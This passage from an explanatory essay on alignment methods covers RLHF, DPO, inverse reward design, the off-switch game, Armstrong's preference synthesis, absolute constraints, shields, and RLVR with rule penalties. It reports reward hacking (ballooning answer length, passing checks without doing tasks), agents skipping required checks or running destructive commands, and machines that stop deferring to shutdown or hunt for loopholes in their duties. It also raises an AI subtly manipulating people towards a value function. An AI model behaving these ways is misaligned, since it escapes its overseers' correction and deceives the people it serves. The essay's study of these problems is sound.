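AI companies use the same idea to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zeng and colleagues describe the standard sequence. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good answers, which is behaviour cloning. After that, people compare pairs of answers, the designer fits a reward model to their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score well on the reward model.

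Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, while the other suggests saying "you were busy". Reinforcement learning should make the polite answer likelier without making the model forget how to write. The usual objective therefore charges the model for moving away from the version it started as, $\pi_0$:

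$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{with solution} \quad \pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the system is penalised for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and the polite one scores 2 points more. With $\beta = 1$ the odds become about 7 to 1 in favour of the polite answer, and with $\beta = 0.5$ they become about 55 to 1. A low $\beta$ also makes the system follow the reward model's errors more closely, which can lead to over-optimisation.

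Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The designer can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, though DPO still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption.

One problem with that assumption is that the people answering may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the answers but is missing from the training data "hidden context". They prove that ordinary preference learning then amounts to a vote by Borda count, which favours options that often beat the alternatives. Suppose 60 of 100 customers care only about speed, and route A saves them 2 minutes. The other 40 are gardeners who consider a crossing as bad as a 20-minute delay, so A leaves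 them 18 minutes worse off. If everyone answers consistently, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even though it leaves customers 6 minutes worse off on average.

The answers may not fit a single set of scores, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* notes. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores for the three options can reproduce those preferences.

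### PARED, a reward from demonstrations alone

Language models already train on demonstrations before anyone compares their answers. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) asked whether those demonstrations could also supply the reward. Their method, PARED, trains a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers, as GAIL does, but the discriminator gets only eight features of each answer. Two are scores from 1 to 10 that another language model gives for helpfulness and harmlessness. The others are the answer's length and its mix of five topics. The discriminator $D$ is a logistic formula over these features, their squares and their products, so the reward, $\ln D$, has 44 weights that a designer can read, plus a constant.

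The main experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 4,000 demonstrations written for either adults or children, with a separate reward for each audience. A third language model compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The percentages are win rates, excluding ties.

| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
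| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED therefore learned something from the demonstrations that imitation had missed, but only when it came after imitation. The simple average in the third row is a simple objective that infers nothing from demonstrations. It did about as well as PARED when training started from the original model, but much worse after fine-tuning. With a different model, Gemma 3-4B, the simple average did better than PARED after fine-tuning, winning 75.9% of comparisons to PARED's 61.8%.

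The designer's choice of features strongly affected the results. After its first fit, the discriminator gave length a positive weight, so longer answers could earn more reward without being any better. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the reward at that point and trained the fine-tuned model on it, average answer length grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, demonstrations outscored the model's own answers only about 8% of the time, and the win rate was 58.1%. Refitting the discriminator during training kept answers near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen reward and 84.6% for a refitted one. Starting from the original model, removing length raised PARED's win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%.

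The demonstrations came from AI models (GPT-5.1 in the main experiment), not people, despite the title. Much of the judgement about what makes a good answer was already in the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so the demonstrations mostly determined how to combine them.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Language models can also write reward functions as ordinary program code. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, which does this for simulated robots:

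1. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate.
3. A separate measure of success, such as how far the robot ran, picks out the best policy.
4. GPT-4 gets a report on how each part of that candidate's reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

After several rounds, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. It also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, using a series of progressively harder tasks. This is good evidence that people are poor at writing detailed rewards. It doesn't show that they are poor at saying what counts as success, since people wrote the measure of success in step 3.

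If that measure is incomplete, the loop can make things worse. Suppose the courier's designer measures parcels delivered per hour. Because people dislike trampled flower beds, a language model might include a penalty for crossing them in one of its 16 drafts. The penalty would slow the courier, so step 3 would reject the draft.

One way to avoid this is to have people judge the results. In REvolve, published in 2025, Rishi Hazra and colleagues had people compare videos of the trained policies on tasks such as simulated driving, and used the comparisons to decide which reward functions to keep. The language model still writes the code, but the measure of success is again human comparison, which has the weaknesses described above.

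### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who writes "fewest minutes" has left a lot out, but has still revealed something about what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, developed this idea in 2017 as inverse reward design. They assume that the designer tried the draft, in their head or in a simulator, on some particular set of situations $\tilde M$. The designer is likelier to write a draft $\tilde w$ if the behaviour it produces there is good by the true reward $w^*$:

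$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\tau) \mid \tau \text{ from the best policy for } \tilde w \text{ in } \tilde M\,]\big)$$

Bayes' rule then turns the draft into probabilities for the true reward, much as Bayesian IRL does with a demonstration.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that crossing a flower bed is as bad as 5 extra minutes of travel and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter. The designer considered two draft rewards, one that counts only minutes and one that adds 5 for each crossing. If the designer was picturing a site with only paths and roads, the courier takes the path under both drafts. The designer then had no reason to prefer either draft, so their choice is no evidence about flower beds and both probabilities stay at 50%.

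Suppose the designer was picturing the courier's actual site, where the minutes-only draft sends it along A and the other draft sends it along B. Suppose also that each minute lost, as measured by the true reward, halves the odds of choosing a draft. If crossings don't matter, A is 2 minutes better and the designer writes the minutes-only draft with probability 4/5. If a crossing matters as much as 5 minutes, A is 3 minutes worse and the probability is 1/9. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, and the designer had seen the flower bed and still wrote "fewest minutes", there is about an 88% chance that they don't mind the courier crossing it.

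A short reward can be good evidence of what its designer wants in the situations they had in mind, but worthless in others. The system can allow for this by planning for the worst reward that is still plausible. Hadfield-Menell's group tested this in a grid world whose designer had considered grass and dirt but not lava. A robot that took the reward literally walked through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously went around it.

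The cautious robot avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, so it would also avoid harmless things that the designer never pictured. A courier robot this cautious might not deliver anything at a site covered in fallen leaves. It also needs information about which situations the designer had in mind, and designers don't usually write those down.

### Waiting for a veto

A courier that isn't sure about the leaves could ask. In 2016 the same researchers formalised Russell's assistance game as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The shared reward is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the machine's actions and $\theta$ represents the parameters only the person knows.

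The person may then do best by teaching rather than acting naturally. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a person who values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Left to herself, she would make two staples, worth \$1.10, but the robot might then make 90 staples, worth \$49.50. If she makes one of each, worth \$1.00, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth \$50. A plain IRL system would wrongly assume that she would make the same choice if left to herself.

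The off-switch game, from 2017, applies the model to shutdown. Let $U$ be how much better an action is than doing nothing, which counts as zero. The machine can act at once and expect $\mathbb{E}[U]$, or switch itself off and get 0. It can also announce its plan and wait. If the person knows $U$ and allows the action only when it is positive, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never below $U$ and never below zero, its average can't be below either alternative:

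$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Waiting is strictly better whenever $U$ could be either positive or negative. In the earlier lawn example, crossing gained 2 minutes if the owner didn't much mind and lost 6 if they did. Here is how the benefit of waiting depends on the courier's confidence that crossing is fine.

| Probability that crossing is fine | Cross at once | Wait for the owner | Benefit of waiting over the best alternative |
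|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| 75% | 0 min | 1.5 min | 1.5 min |
| 90% | 1.2 min | 1.8 min | 0.6 min |
| 99% | 1.92 min | 1.98 min | 0.06 min |

At 99% the benefit is under four seconds, so a courier that loses ten seconds by asking would cross without asking. At 100% there is no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has objected that a machine that has learned all it expects to learn has no further reason to defer.

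This does little harm if the courier's confidence is justified, because the owner would nearly always have agreed, but it is dangerous if the courier is wrong. Suppose its reward model has a weight for damage to grass but none for the hedgehogs that live in it. Each time the owner says no, the courier refines its estimate of what the grass is worth. Eventually it becomes certain of that estimate and stops asking. In 2018, Ryan Carey gave formal examples in which a programmer's mistake in the set of possible rewards removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. A broader set of possible rewards helps, but the designer still has to include hedgehogs or leave room for considerations like them.

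The result also depends on the machine's estimate of how reliable the person is. If the courier is at 90% confidence and assigns probability $e$ to the owner giving the wrong answer, waiting is worth $1.8(1-e) - 0.6e$ minutes, compared with 1.2 for crossing at once. When $e$ is above one quarter, the courier therefore does better by its own estimate to ignore the owner. This is sensible if the owner really is that unreliable, but the courier would behave the same way if its model of people were too pessimistic.

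### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Stuart Armstrong helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal both what someone wants and how rational they are. In 2019, while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he published a research agenda that looks for preferences in people's thoughts instead, and gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explains that people may lie about what they want or act against it, but usually have some internal picture in which one outcome looks better than another. By his definition, preferences lie in those pictures.

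The agenda builds them up into a utility function, which gives a number to each possible course of events:

1. Ask the person brief hypothetical questions to bring out their partial preferences, which *Simple and composite partial preferences* illustrates with judgements like "this painting is better than that one". Each compares a few outcomes with everything else held fixed, and has a strength, or weight. The questions are brief so as not to lead the person.
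2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to situations the person has never considered.
3. Combine them into one function, giving stronger preferences more weight.
4. Adjust the weights to suit the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous".
5. Let the person's views about the procedure itself, such as a liking for simplicity, alter how it combines everything.
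6. Check that the result isn't disastrous.

Armstrong chose a utility function as the end product because he expects it to be stable. He argues in the interview that people with inconsistent preferences needlessly lose things they value, and that they will tend to become more consistent as they gain control over their own minds. He would rather choose where preferences end up than let them drift.

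Step 3 is harder than addition. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with weight 1. The third preference already follows from the other two, but adding it in would widen the gap between A and C from 1 to 2. The post instead treats each preference as a spring that tries to hold two outcomes a certain distance apart. If preference $i$ ranks $H_i$ above $G_i$ with weight $w_i$, the combined function $U$ minimises

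$$\sum_i w_i \big[\,w_i - (U(H_i) - U(G_i))\,\big]^2$$

For A, B and C, this puts B in the middle and A and C 4/3 apart.

*Full toy model for preference learning*, the formula's main demonstration, uses a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the correct bin to one in the wrong bin with weight 20, and it prefers the correct bin to the floor and the floor to the wrong bin with weight 12 each. Each weight is 3 lower for eggs. The formula values each correctly sorted cube at 10.46 and each egg at 8.60, and penalises mistakes by the same amounts. A meta-preference for treating cubes and eggs alike moves every weight one point closer to its counterpart, which changes the values to about 9.84 and 9.22.

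The conveyor belt that brings in the objects causes more trouble. The robot dislikes objects moving along it but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else, so the procedure gives the two groups of outcomes the same average value. An egg at the start of the belt then gets a value of +2 and one that leaves the room gets −2, though the common-sense values would be 0 and −4. Armstrong admits that +2 and −2 are odd. A second meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, removes these values.

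But the reasonable-sounding meta-preference that removed the belt values also removed the robot's only reason for caution. Later in the example, strange objects start to arrive, some of them alive or glowing, and the robot can press a button to stop them. If only the bins count, it has no reason to press the button. If it also dislikes objects leaving on the belt, a cautious robot might press it in case some of these things count as cubes. There is also no single correct way to extend the robot's preferences to a purple cube, which it could ignore, count as partly a cube or put in a bin between the two. Armstrong's later work, which he discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), concentrates on this problem of extending a concept when the old way of describing the world no longer works.

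One of several objections readers raised to the agenda concerned Armstrong's claim that standard machine learning should be able to extend partial preferences to all situations. A reader asked how it could do that for a preference for happy conscious experiences, when nobody knows how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is conscious. Armstrong agreed that machine learning can't do this yet, but said the difficulty belongs to an earlier step, which connects the symbols in someone's head to things in the world. Armstrong seems right about where the difficulty belongs, but the agenda still needs an answer to it.

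*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* argues that the procedure has too many hand-designed parts. It compares this to image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand before larger models with far fewer hand-designed features worked better. The post also suggests that eliciting partial preferences may hide much of the difficulty, and warns against trusting meta-preferences because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. A reader replied that people might be reluctant to accept values from a model they can't inspect.

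Armstrong expects most people who are told "this is what you really prefer" to answer "no!". He suggests involving them in the process, and perhaps having the AI subtly manipulate them towards the result if it seems safe. One reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change the function, and warned that they would trust it less if they found out about the manipulation. That is a serious problem for a method meant to respect what people want.

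A more basic objection is that some values may have no common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this criticism of utility functions in general. Armstrong thinks outright conflict is rare because some compromise is nearly always available. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

Armstrong (2020), in *Preference synthesis illustrated*, tried preference synthesis on his own ranking of the Star Wars films. He thought *Revenge of the Sith* was a decent film and wanted to put it higher, but it lost every one-to-one comparison with the films outside its trilogy. He concluded that his ranking hadn't existed until he made it, and that it could have come out differently. Nor does he claim that the method discovers a utility function that was there all along. For a whole set of values, he hopes that differences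 in the result won't matter much and that any sensible version of the procedure would avoid disaster.

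## The case for a simple objective with restricted actions

A designer who mainly wants to avoid disaster may not need to combine a person's preferences. The designer can forbid the courier from crossing the flower bed without having to work out whether a crossing is as bad as 3 extra minutes or 5. The objective can remain "fewest minutes".

### Objectives and rules that people can check

A short objective is easy to check. Anyone with a stopwatch can calculate the courier's reward, whereas the largest Google Maps model had 360 million parameters. Restrictions can be easy to check too, because bad acts are often easier to recognise than progress. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give the example of an AI agent that makes phone calls for people. A simple program can detect a call outside business hours, but it can't tell whether a call is making progress.

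Li and Shi ran into the same problem when they tried to measure progress at fixing software bugs. The natural measure is the share of failing tests that now pass. But two-thirds of the 48 bugs they looked at had only one failing test, which left no partial progress to measure. On the others, a model with 30 billion parameters made 156 attempts without getting a single test to pass. Progress is easier to measure in a formal proof, where a computer can count the remaining goals.

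People can also read a written rule and argue about it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) make this point in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, against a suggestion by Russell and others that IRL could teach machines to behave ethically. People judge an act partly by the reasons for it and the norms behind it. A robot in a queue might explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work. Arnold and colleagues doubt that a system trained only to infer preferences could give such explanations. They also worry that when it makes a mistake, nobody can find the faulty rule and change it.

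This complaint seems too strong for small reward functions. The courier's inferred reward has two weights, and an owner who thinks 5 minutes per crossing is too low can raise it. The complaint applies much better to a large neural network.

A system that learns from people can also pick up their faults. Arnold and colleagues describe an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs \$30 and is worth \$60 to the agent. Buying it gains the agent 30, while stealing it gains $60 - 100p$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of getting caught and 100 is the punishment, so stealing is better whenever $p$ is below 30%. IRL would infer from this behaviour that shoplifting is fine. But this agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a hand-written reward, so a simple objective does no better until someone adds a rule against leaving with unpaid goods.

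Arnold and colleagues' most technical argument concerns rules that depend on history. Their example amounts to walking back and forth through a middle room. An agent that came in from the left must leave on the right, and vice versa. If the state records only which room the agent is in, any reward function has an optimal policy under which the agent always leaves the middle room by the same door, which breaks the rule half the time. They conclude that no reward function over those states captures the rule.

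An ordinary reward works once the state includes the previous room, so the proof doesn't count against rewards in general. It does show an advantage of writing the rule down, because the designer can see from the rule what the state has to include, but can't learn this from IRL. Including the whole history would cover every possible rule, but then the agent would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise.

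Arnold and colleagues don't think anyone can write down all of morality. They propose a hybrid system that keeps explicit rules, maximises reward within them, and can learn new rules from instructions or observed behaviour.

A mistaken restriction may also be less harmful than a mistaken reward. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse human extinction. If the owner turns out not to mind about the flowers, the ban adds 2 minutes to each trip until someone lifts it.

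### Barrington's case for absolute constraints

In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington offers four safety arguments for giving AI systems some prohibitions that hold no matter how much good breaking them would do.

One argument for restricting actions is that a system that chooses a terrible act is probably faulty. For example, suppose its designers give a one-in-a-million chance that people would want it to kill millions, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that a fault would make it favour doing so. If the system then decides to kill millions, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 that it is faulty, so forbidding the act loses almost nothing. The argument is much weaker for a rule against crossing flower beds, because the owner may well want the courier to cross one for an urgent delivery. It therefore supports forbidding a short list of terrible acts rather than a long list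 of ordinary ones.

A second reason is that a system could be right about what is most valuable and still do something people have good reason to forbid. Barrington imagines that the resources needed to make 100 humans happy could support a million other beings, each ten times happier. A system that maximises wellbeing might replace humanity with them. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are worth more, but a capable system might find evidence against a false belief or draw other false conclusions from it. For example, it might decide that human DNA is what matters and fill the world with unconscious creatures that carry it. The designers could instead prohibit the system from causing human extinction, which doesn't require it to believe anything false.

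Barrington's third reason is that a reinforcement learning system tries actions before it knows whether they are good, and some actions are too harmful to try even once. Practising in a simulator helps, but no simulator matches the world exactly. A prohibition can make up for some of the mismatch with little loss in performance, since the forbidden actions are hardly ever the best ones.

The last reason concerns shutdown. In the off-switch game, the machine leaves its switch alone because it is uncertain what people want. A system with Barrington's constraints could have a duty not to interfere with the switch even if it preferred to stay on. He accepts that such a system would have a reason to look for loopholes in its duties.

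*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety will depend largely on whether AI systems reject opportunities to go rogue, and much less on whether they share people's long-term goals.

### Almost every act carries some risk

D'Alessandro objects that nearly everything an AI system could do has some chance of causing serious harm, so banning every action that carries such a chance would leave the system unable to act. Even on the path, the courier has a tiny chance of knocking someone over.

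Ranking safety strictly above speed doesn't solve this, because even the smallest reduction in risk would still outweigh any saving in time. The philosopher Shelly Kagan wrote that people who followed such a principle would "have to stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that theories with absolute priorities tend to become irrelevant to real decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

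*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) shows that if we ignore any risk below some threshold, whether an action is allowed can depend on how its risk is divided up. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore risks below 0.3%. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 people in it if it went astray, so he can't fire. Doris's has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 people in it and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101. Both risks are below her threshold, so she can fire, although the expected number of deaths is 0.4 in either case.

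In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington proposes rounding the expected harm instead of the probability. For each act, the system multiplies the seriousness of each possible violation by its probability, adds up the results and rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some unit. It then picks the act with the smallest rounded total, using ordinary value to break ties.

Suppose the courier rounds to the nearest 0.0001 expected serious injuries. At walking pace, the path has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, which rounds to zero, so the courier can decide based on how many minutes the route takes. Racing along the path raises the risk to one in 1,000, which doesn't round to zero, so the courier can't do it while a safer option is available, however urgent the parcel. The courier also has to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of injuring 1,000 people, because that is 0.001 expected injuries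 as well. If every option is dangerous, the method still ranks the less dangerous ones higher.

But small risks add up. Over a million careful trips, the courier should expect to injure one person, even though the risk of each trip rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as a system takes more risks, which in effect gives it a budget for total risk. A company with 1,000 couriers would have to share that budget among them.

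Oddly, the rounding can also require an action that would be wrong whichever way the uncertainty was resolved. In another of Barrington's examples, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills her and not pulling it lets many others die. Otherwise, pulling it only frightens her. If a 1% risk of killing is permissible and enough other people are in danger, Ronnie should pull the trigger. Yet if he knew whether the loaded chamber was next, he should refrain in either case, because the shot would either certainly kill Amber or frighten her without saving anyone. Barrington accepts this as a natural part of having a limit on risk.

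Someone has to choose the unit, and D'Alessandro considers any such threshold arbitrary. In response to a similar worry, Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive thresholds from how frequently a system's components fail and what its intended use can tolerate. That method is probably good enough for a courier, but nobody has failure rates for events such as human extinction.

Rules can also conflict. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a delivery robot that can save a drowning person only by risking pushing someone else off a bridge. The paper proposes teaching the robot which reasons take priority, so that a rescue can override some safety constraints. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) ranks "don't kill" above a user's request for coffee, but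 acknowledges that ranking rules gets harder when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain. Each added priority or exception also makes the rules harder to check, and being easy to check was supposed to be their advantage.

Broad principles can be dangerous in themselves. D'Alessandro's main example is the principle that harms count for much more than benefits. That principle can imply that having children is wrong, because every life includes some suffering, and a powerful system might act on that conclusion. This is a reason to forbid specific acts rather than give a system a general moral theory.

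### Masks and shields

An action mask is the simplest way to enforce a prohibition. Before the system acts, a program gives each action a value $m(s,a)$ of 1 if the rules allow it and 0 if they don't. It then removes the forbidden actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} m(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

With A masked, a courier that copied the person's choices (A 10%, B 80%, C 10%) would take B on 89% of trips and C on 11%, while one that minimises time would always take B. Arnold and colleagues give a similar example with a small grid that has two goals. A one-line rule forbids the easier goal, even though it may give more reward, and the agent learns to go to the other one.

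*Bounded Morality* (2026) represents a prohibition as a score of minus infinity for any plan that breaks it, and notes that this can save a lot of computation. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about a million plans. If a rule removes one action at every step, only about 59,000 are left.

A mask can act too late. Suppose a heavily loaded courier needs 3 metres to stop and is 2 metres from the flower bed. Every action now takes it into the flowers, so there is nothing useful left to mask. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields, which deal with this by planning backwards from the violation:

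1. The designer writes a rule, such as "never enter the flower bed", and a model of whatever affects it, such as the courier's position and speed.
2. A program marks every state that breaks the rule.
3. It also marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until there are no more to mark.
4. While the courier is working, the shield replaces any action that could lead to a marked state.

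If the courier starts in an unmarked state, it always has at least one safe action. The shield therefore keeps the courier out of the flower bed whatever it has learned, provided the model is correct. But the courier might need 4 metres to stop on a wet path, and if the stopping distance in the model is 3 metres, the shield would let it go too fast.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) tests a simpler check. Before each step, its agent compares the planned action with the alternatives and switches if one of them leads to a state that ranks higher under its rules, such as one outside a hazard zone. It then continues with the rest of its original plan. Because the check looks only one step ahead, it could also come too late for the heavy courier.

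Designers can add a mask or shield after training, but the agent usually behaves better if it trains with one from the start. A courier trained with the ban would learn to start along the path, while one trained without it would keep heading for the flower bed and getting stuck at the edge.

When nobody can write an exact model, checking actions requires judgement. Barrington suggests training two modules, a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that blocks those that are too risky. The maximiser should learn not to propose actions the vetoer will reject, though it could equally learn which bad actions the vetoer fails to block.

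Barrington also suggests training a single system with a reward that punishes overly risky actions even when they turn out well. For example, a painkiller might cure headaches but have a 50% chance of killing the patient. Standard reinforcement learning would reward prescribing it when it worked and punish prescribing it when it killed, but Barrington would punish the prescription in both cases because the risk was too high. Since breaking the constraint never earns more reward, he expects that training would not push the system to abandon it.

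### The price of a crossing

The courier's owner might tolerate an occasional crossing. Suppose the budget is an average of 0.1 crossings per trip, the person's own rate. Route C doesn't help, because it takes longer than B without saving any crossings. Each trip switched from B to A saves 2 minutes, so the best policy uses up the budget by taking A on 10% of trips and B on 90%. The average trip then takes $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.8$ minutes.

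| Restriction | Shares of A, B, C | Average minutes | Crossings per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 0%, 0% | 4.0 | 100 |
| Budget of 0.1 crossings per trip | 10%, 90%, 0% | 5.8 | 10 |
| Prohibition | 0%, 100%, 0% | 6.0 | 0 |
| The person, for comparison | 10%, 80%, 10% | 6.1 | 10 |

Larger problems need a more general method. The usual one puts a price on the cost, called a Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$. With $J_R$ for the expected return, $J_C$ for the expected cost and $d$ for the cap, the problem becomes

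$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For any fixed penalty, the inner part is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The outer part finds the penalty at which the best achievable score is lowest. With a penalty of $\lambda$ minutes per crossing, A counts as $4 + \lambda$ minutes and B as 6. The best score is therefore $-\min(4+\lambda,\, 6) + 0.1\lambda$, which is $-4$ at a penalty of 0, $-4.9$ at 1, $-5.8$ at 2 and $-5.7$ at 3. It is lowest at 2 minutes per crossing, where A and B tie and the courier can mix them.

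Those 2 minutes are the time one more crossing would save, not the harm it would do. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 crossings, for example, would shorten the average trip by 0.2 minutes, to 5.6. The inferred reward put the harm of a crossing at 5 minutes. If that is right, every crossing within the budget saves 2 minutes but does 5 minutes' worth of harm, so the prohibition would be better, and it would add only 12 seconds to the average trip.

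The designer usually doesn't know the right price in advance, so the training program adjusts it after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 1, the price starts at zero, and the courier finds the best policy for each price. For the first three rounds, it takes A on every trip and goes over the budget by 0.9 each time, so the price rises to 0.9, then 1.8, then 2.7. The courier then switches entirely to B, and the price falls by 0.1 a round until it drops below 2 and A is best again. From then on, the courier takes A in one round out of ten and B in the rest. Its average over those ten rounds meets the budget exactly, but if training stopped at any point, the designer would have a courier that always crosses or never does.

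Real training changes the policy more gradually, but *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes similar swings as a common problem with these methods. One alternative is to apply a fixed penalty only above the cap. If the penalty is 3 minutes per crossing, the courier gains 2 minutes from each crossing within the cap and loses 1 from each crossing beyond it, so it stops at 10%. If the penalty is 1 minute, the courier gains from every crossing and always takes A.

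Hazra and colleagues prove that their version reaches the right solution, apart from approximation errors, if the penalty is at least as large as the multiplier. Their version also gives a small bonus for staying under the cap, to make training smoother. The bonus has to level off, or the system becomes too cautious to reach its goal.

### Rewards that a program can check

The main use of simple objectives today is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which AI companies use to train language models on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model produces a solution and a program checks it, for instance by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running tests on the code. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Unlike RLHF, RLVR doesn't need a learned model of what people like, but the language model may still find ways to pass the check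 without doing the task.

In the usual training method, as Li and Shi explain, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so before any division the successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures $-0.25$. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

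Checking only the result also ignores how the agent reached it. An agent could skip a bank's identity checks while fixing a billing error and still get full reward. Li and Shi point out that breaking such rules often makes an agent look more successful, because shortcuts save time.

### Penalising the path

Their method, RLVP, adds a program that checks each action against written rules. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty, and an action the rules require, such as looking up an account before changing it, gets a credit. The reward for the final result stays the same. The penalties also give the agent something to learn from when every attempt fails. Suppose four attempts all fail but two of them break a rule. With a penalty of 1, their path scores are 0, 0, $-1$ and $-1$, so the two clean attempts have an advantage of 0.5 and the other two have $-0.5$.

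On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on results broke rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with RLVP broke almost no rules and still succeeded. Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents type real commands into a computer, and penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete whole directories. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each method. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

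| | RLVP | Reward for results only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The agent caused far less damage, and it didn't achieve this by doing less. But both versions failed at most tasks, so it isn't clear how much the penalty would reduce the performance of a model that usually succeeds. An average of 0.66 violations is also a lot if one of them deletes a customer's database. The program that detects a forbidden command before it runs could presumably also block it, but Li and Shi don't compare RLVP with blocking.

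A penalty by itself doesn't work. If the courier's only reward were a penalty for each crossing, it could get a perfect score by never leaving the door. Li and Shi saw this problem in a separate test of a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematical proofs. When the only signal was a penalty for invalid proof steps, success fell to nearly zero in all three runs. With an added credit for progress, one run recovered and the other two stayed at zero. Three kinds of reward without penalties worked every time.

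They draw four rules for designing penalties:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the reward for results as the main reason to act.
3. Give credit for the correct action as well as a penalty for the wrong one.
4. Make sure the agent actually tries the correct action during training, and base the penalty on something that is hard to game.

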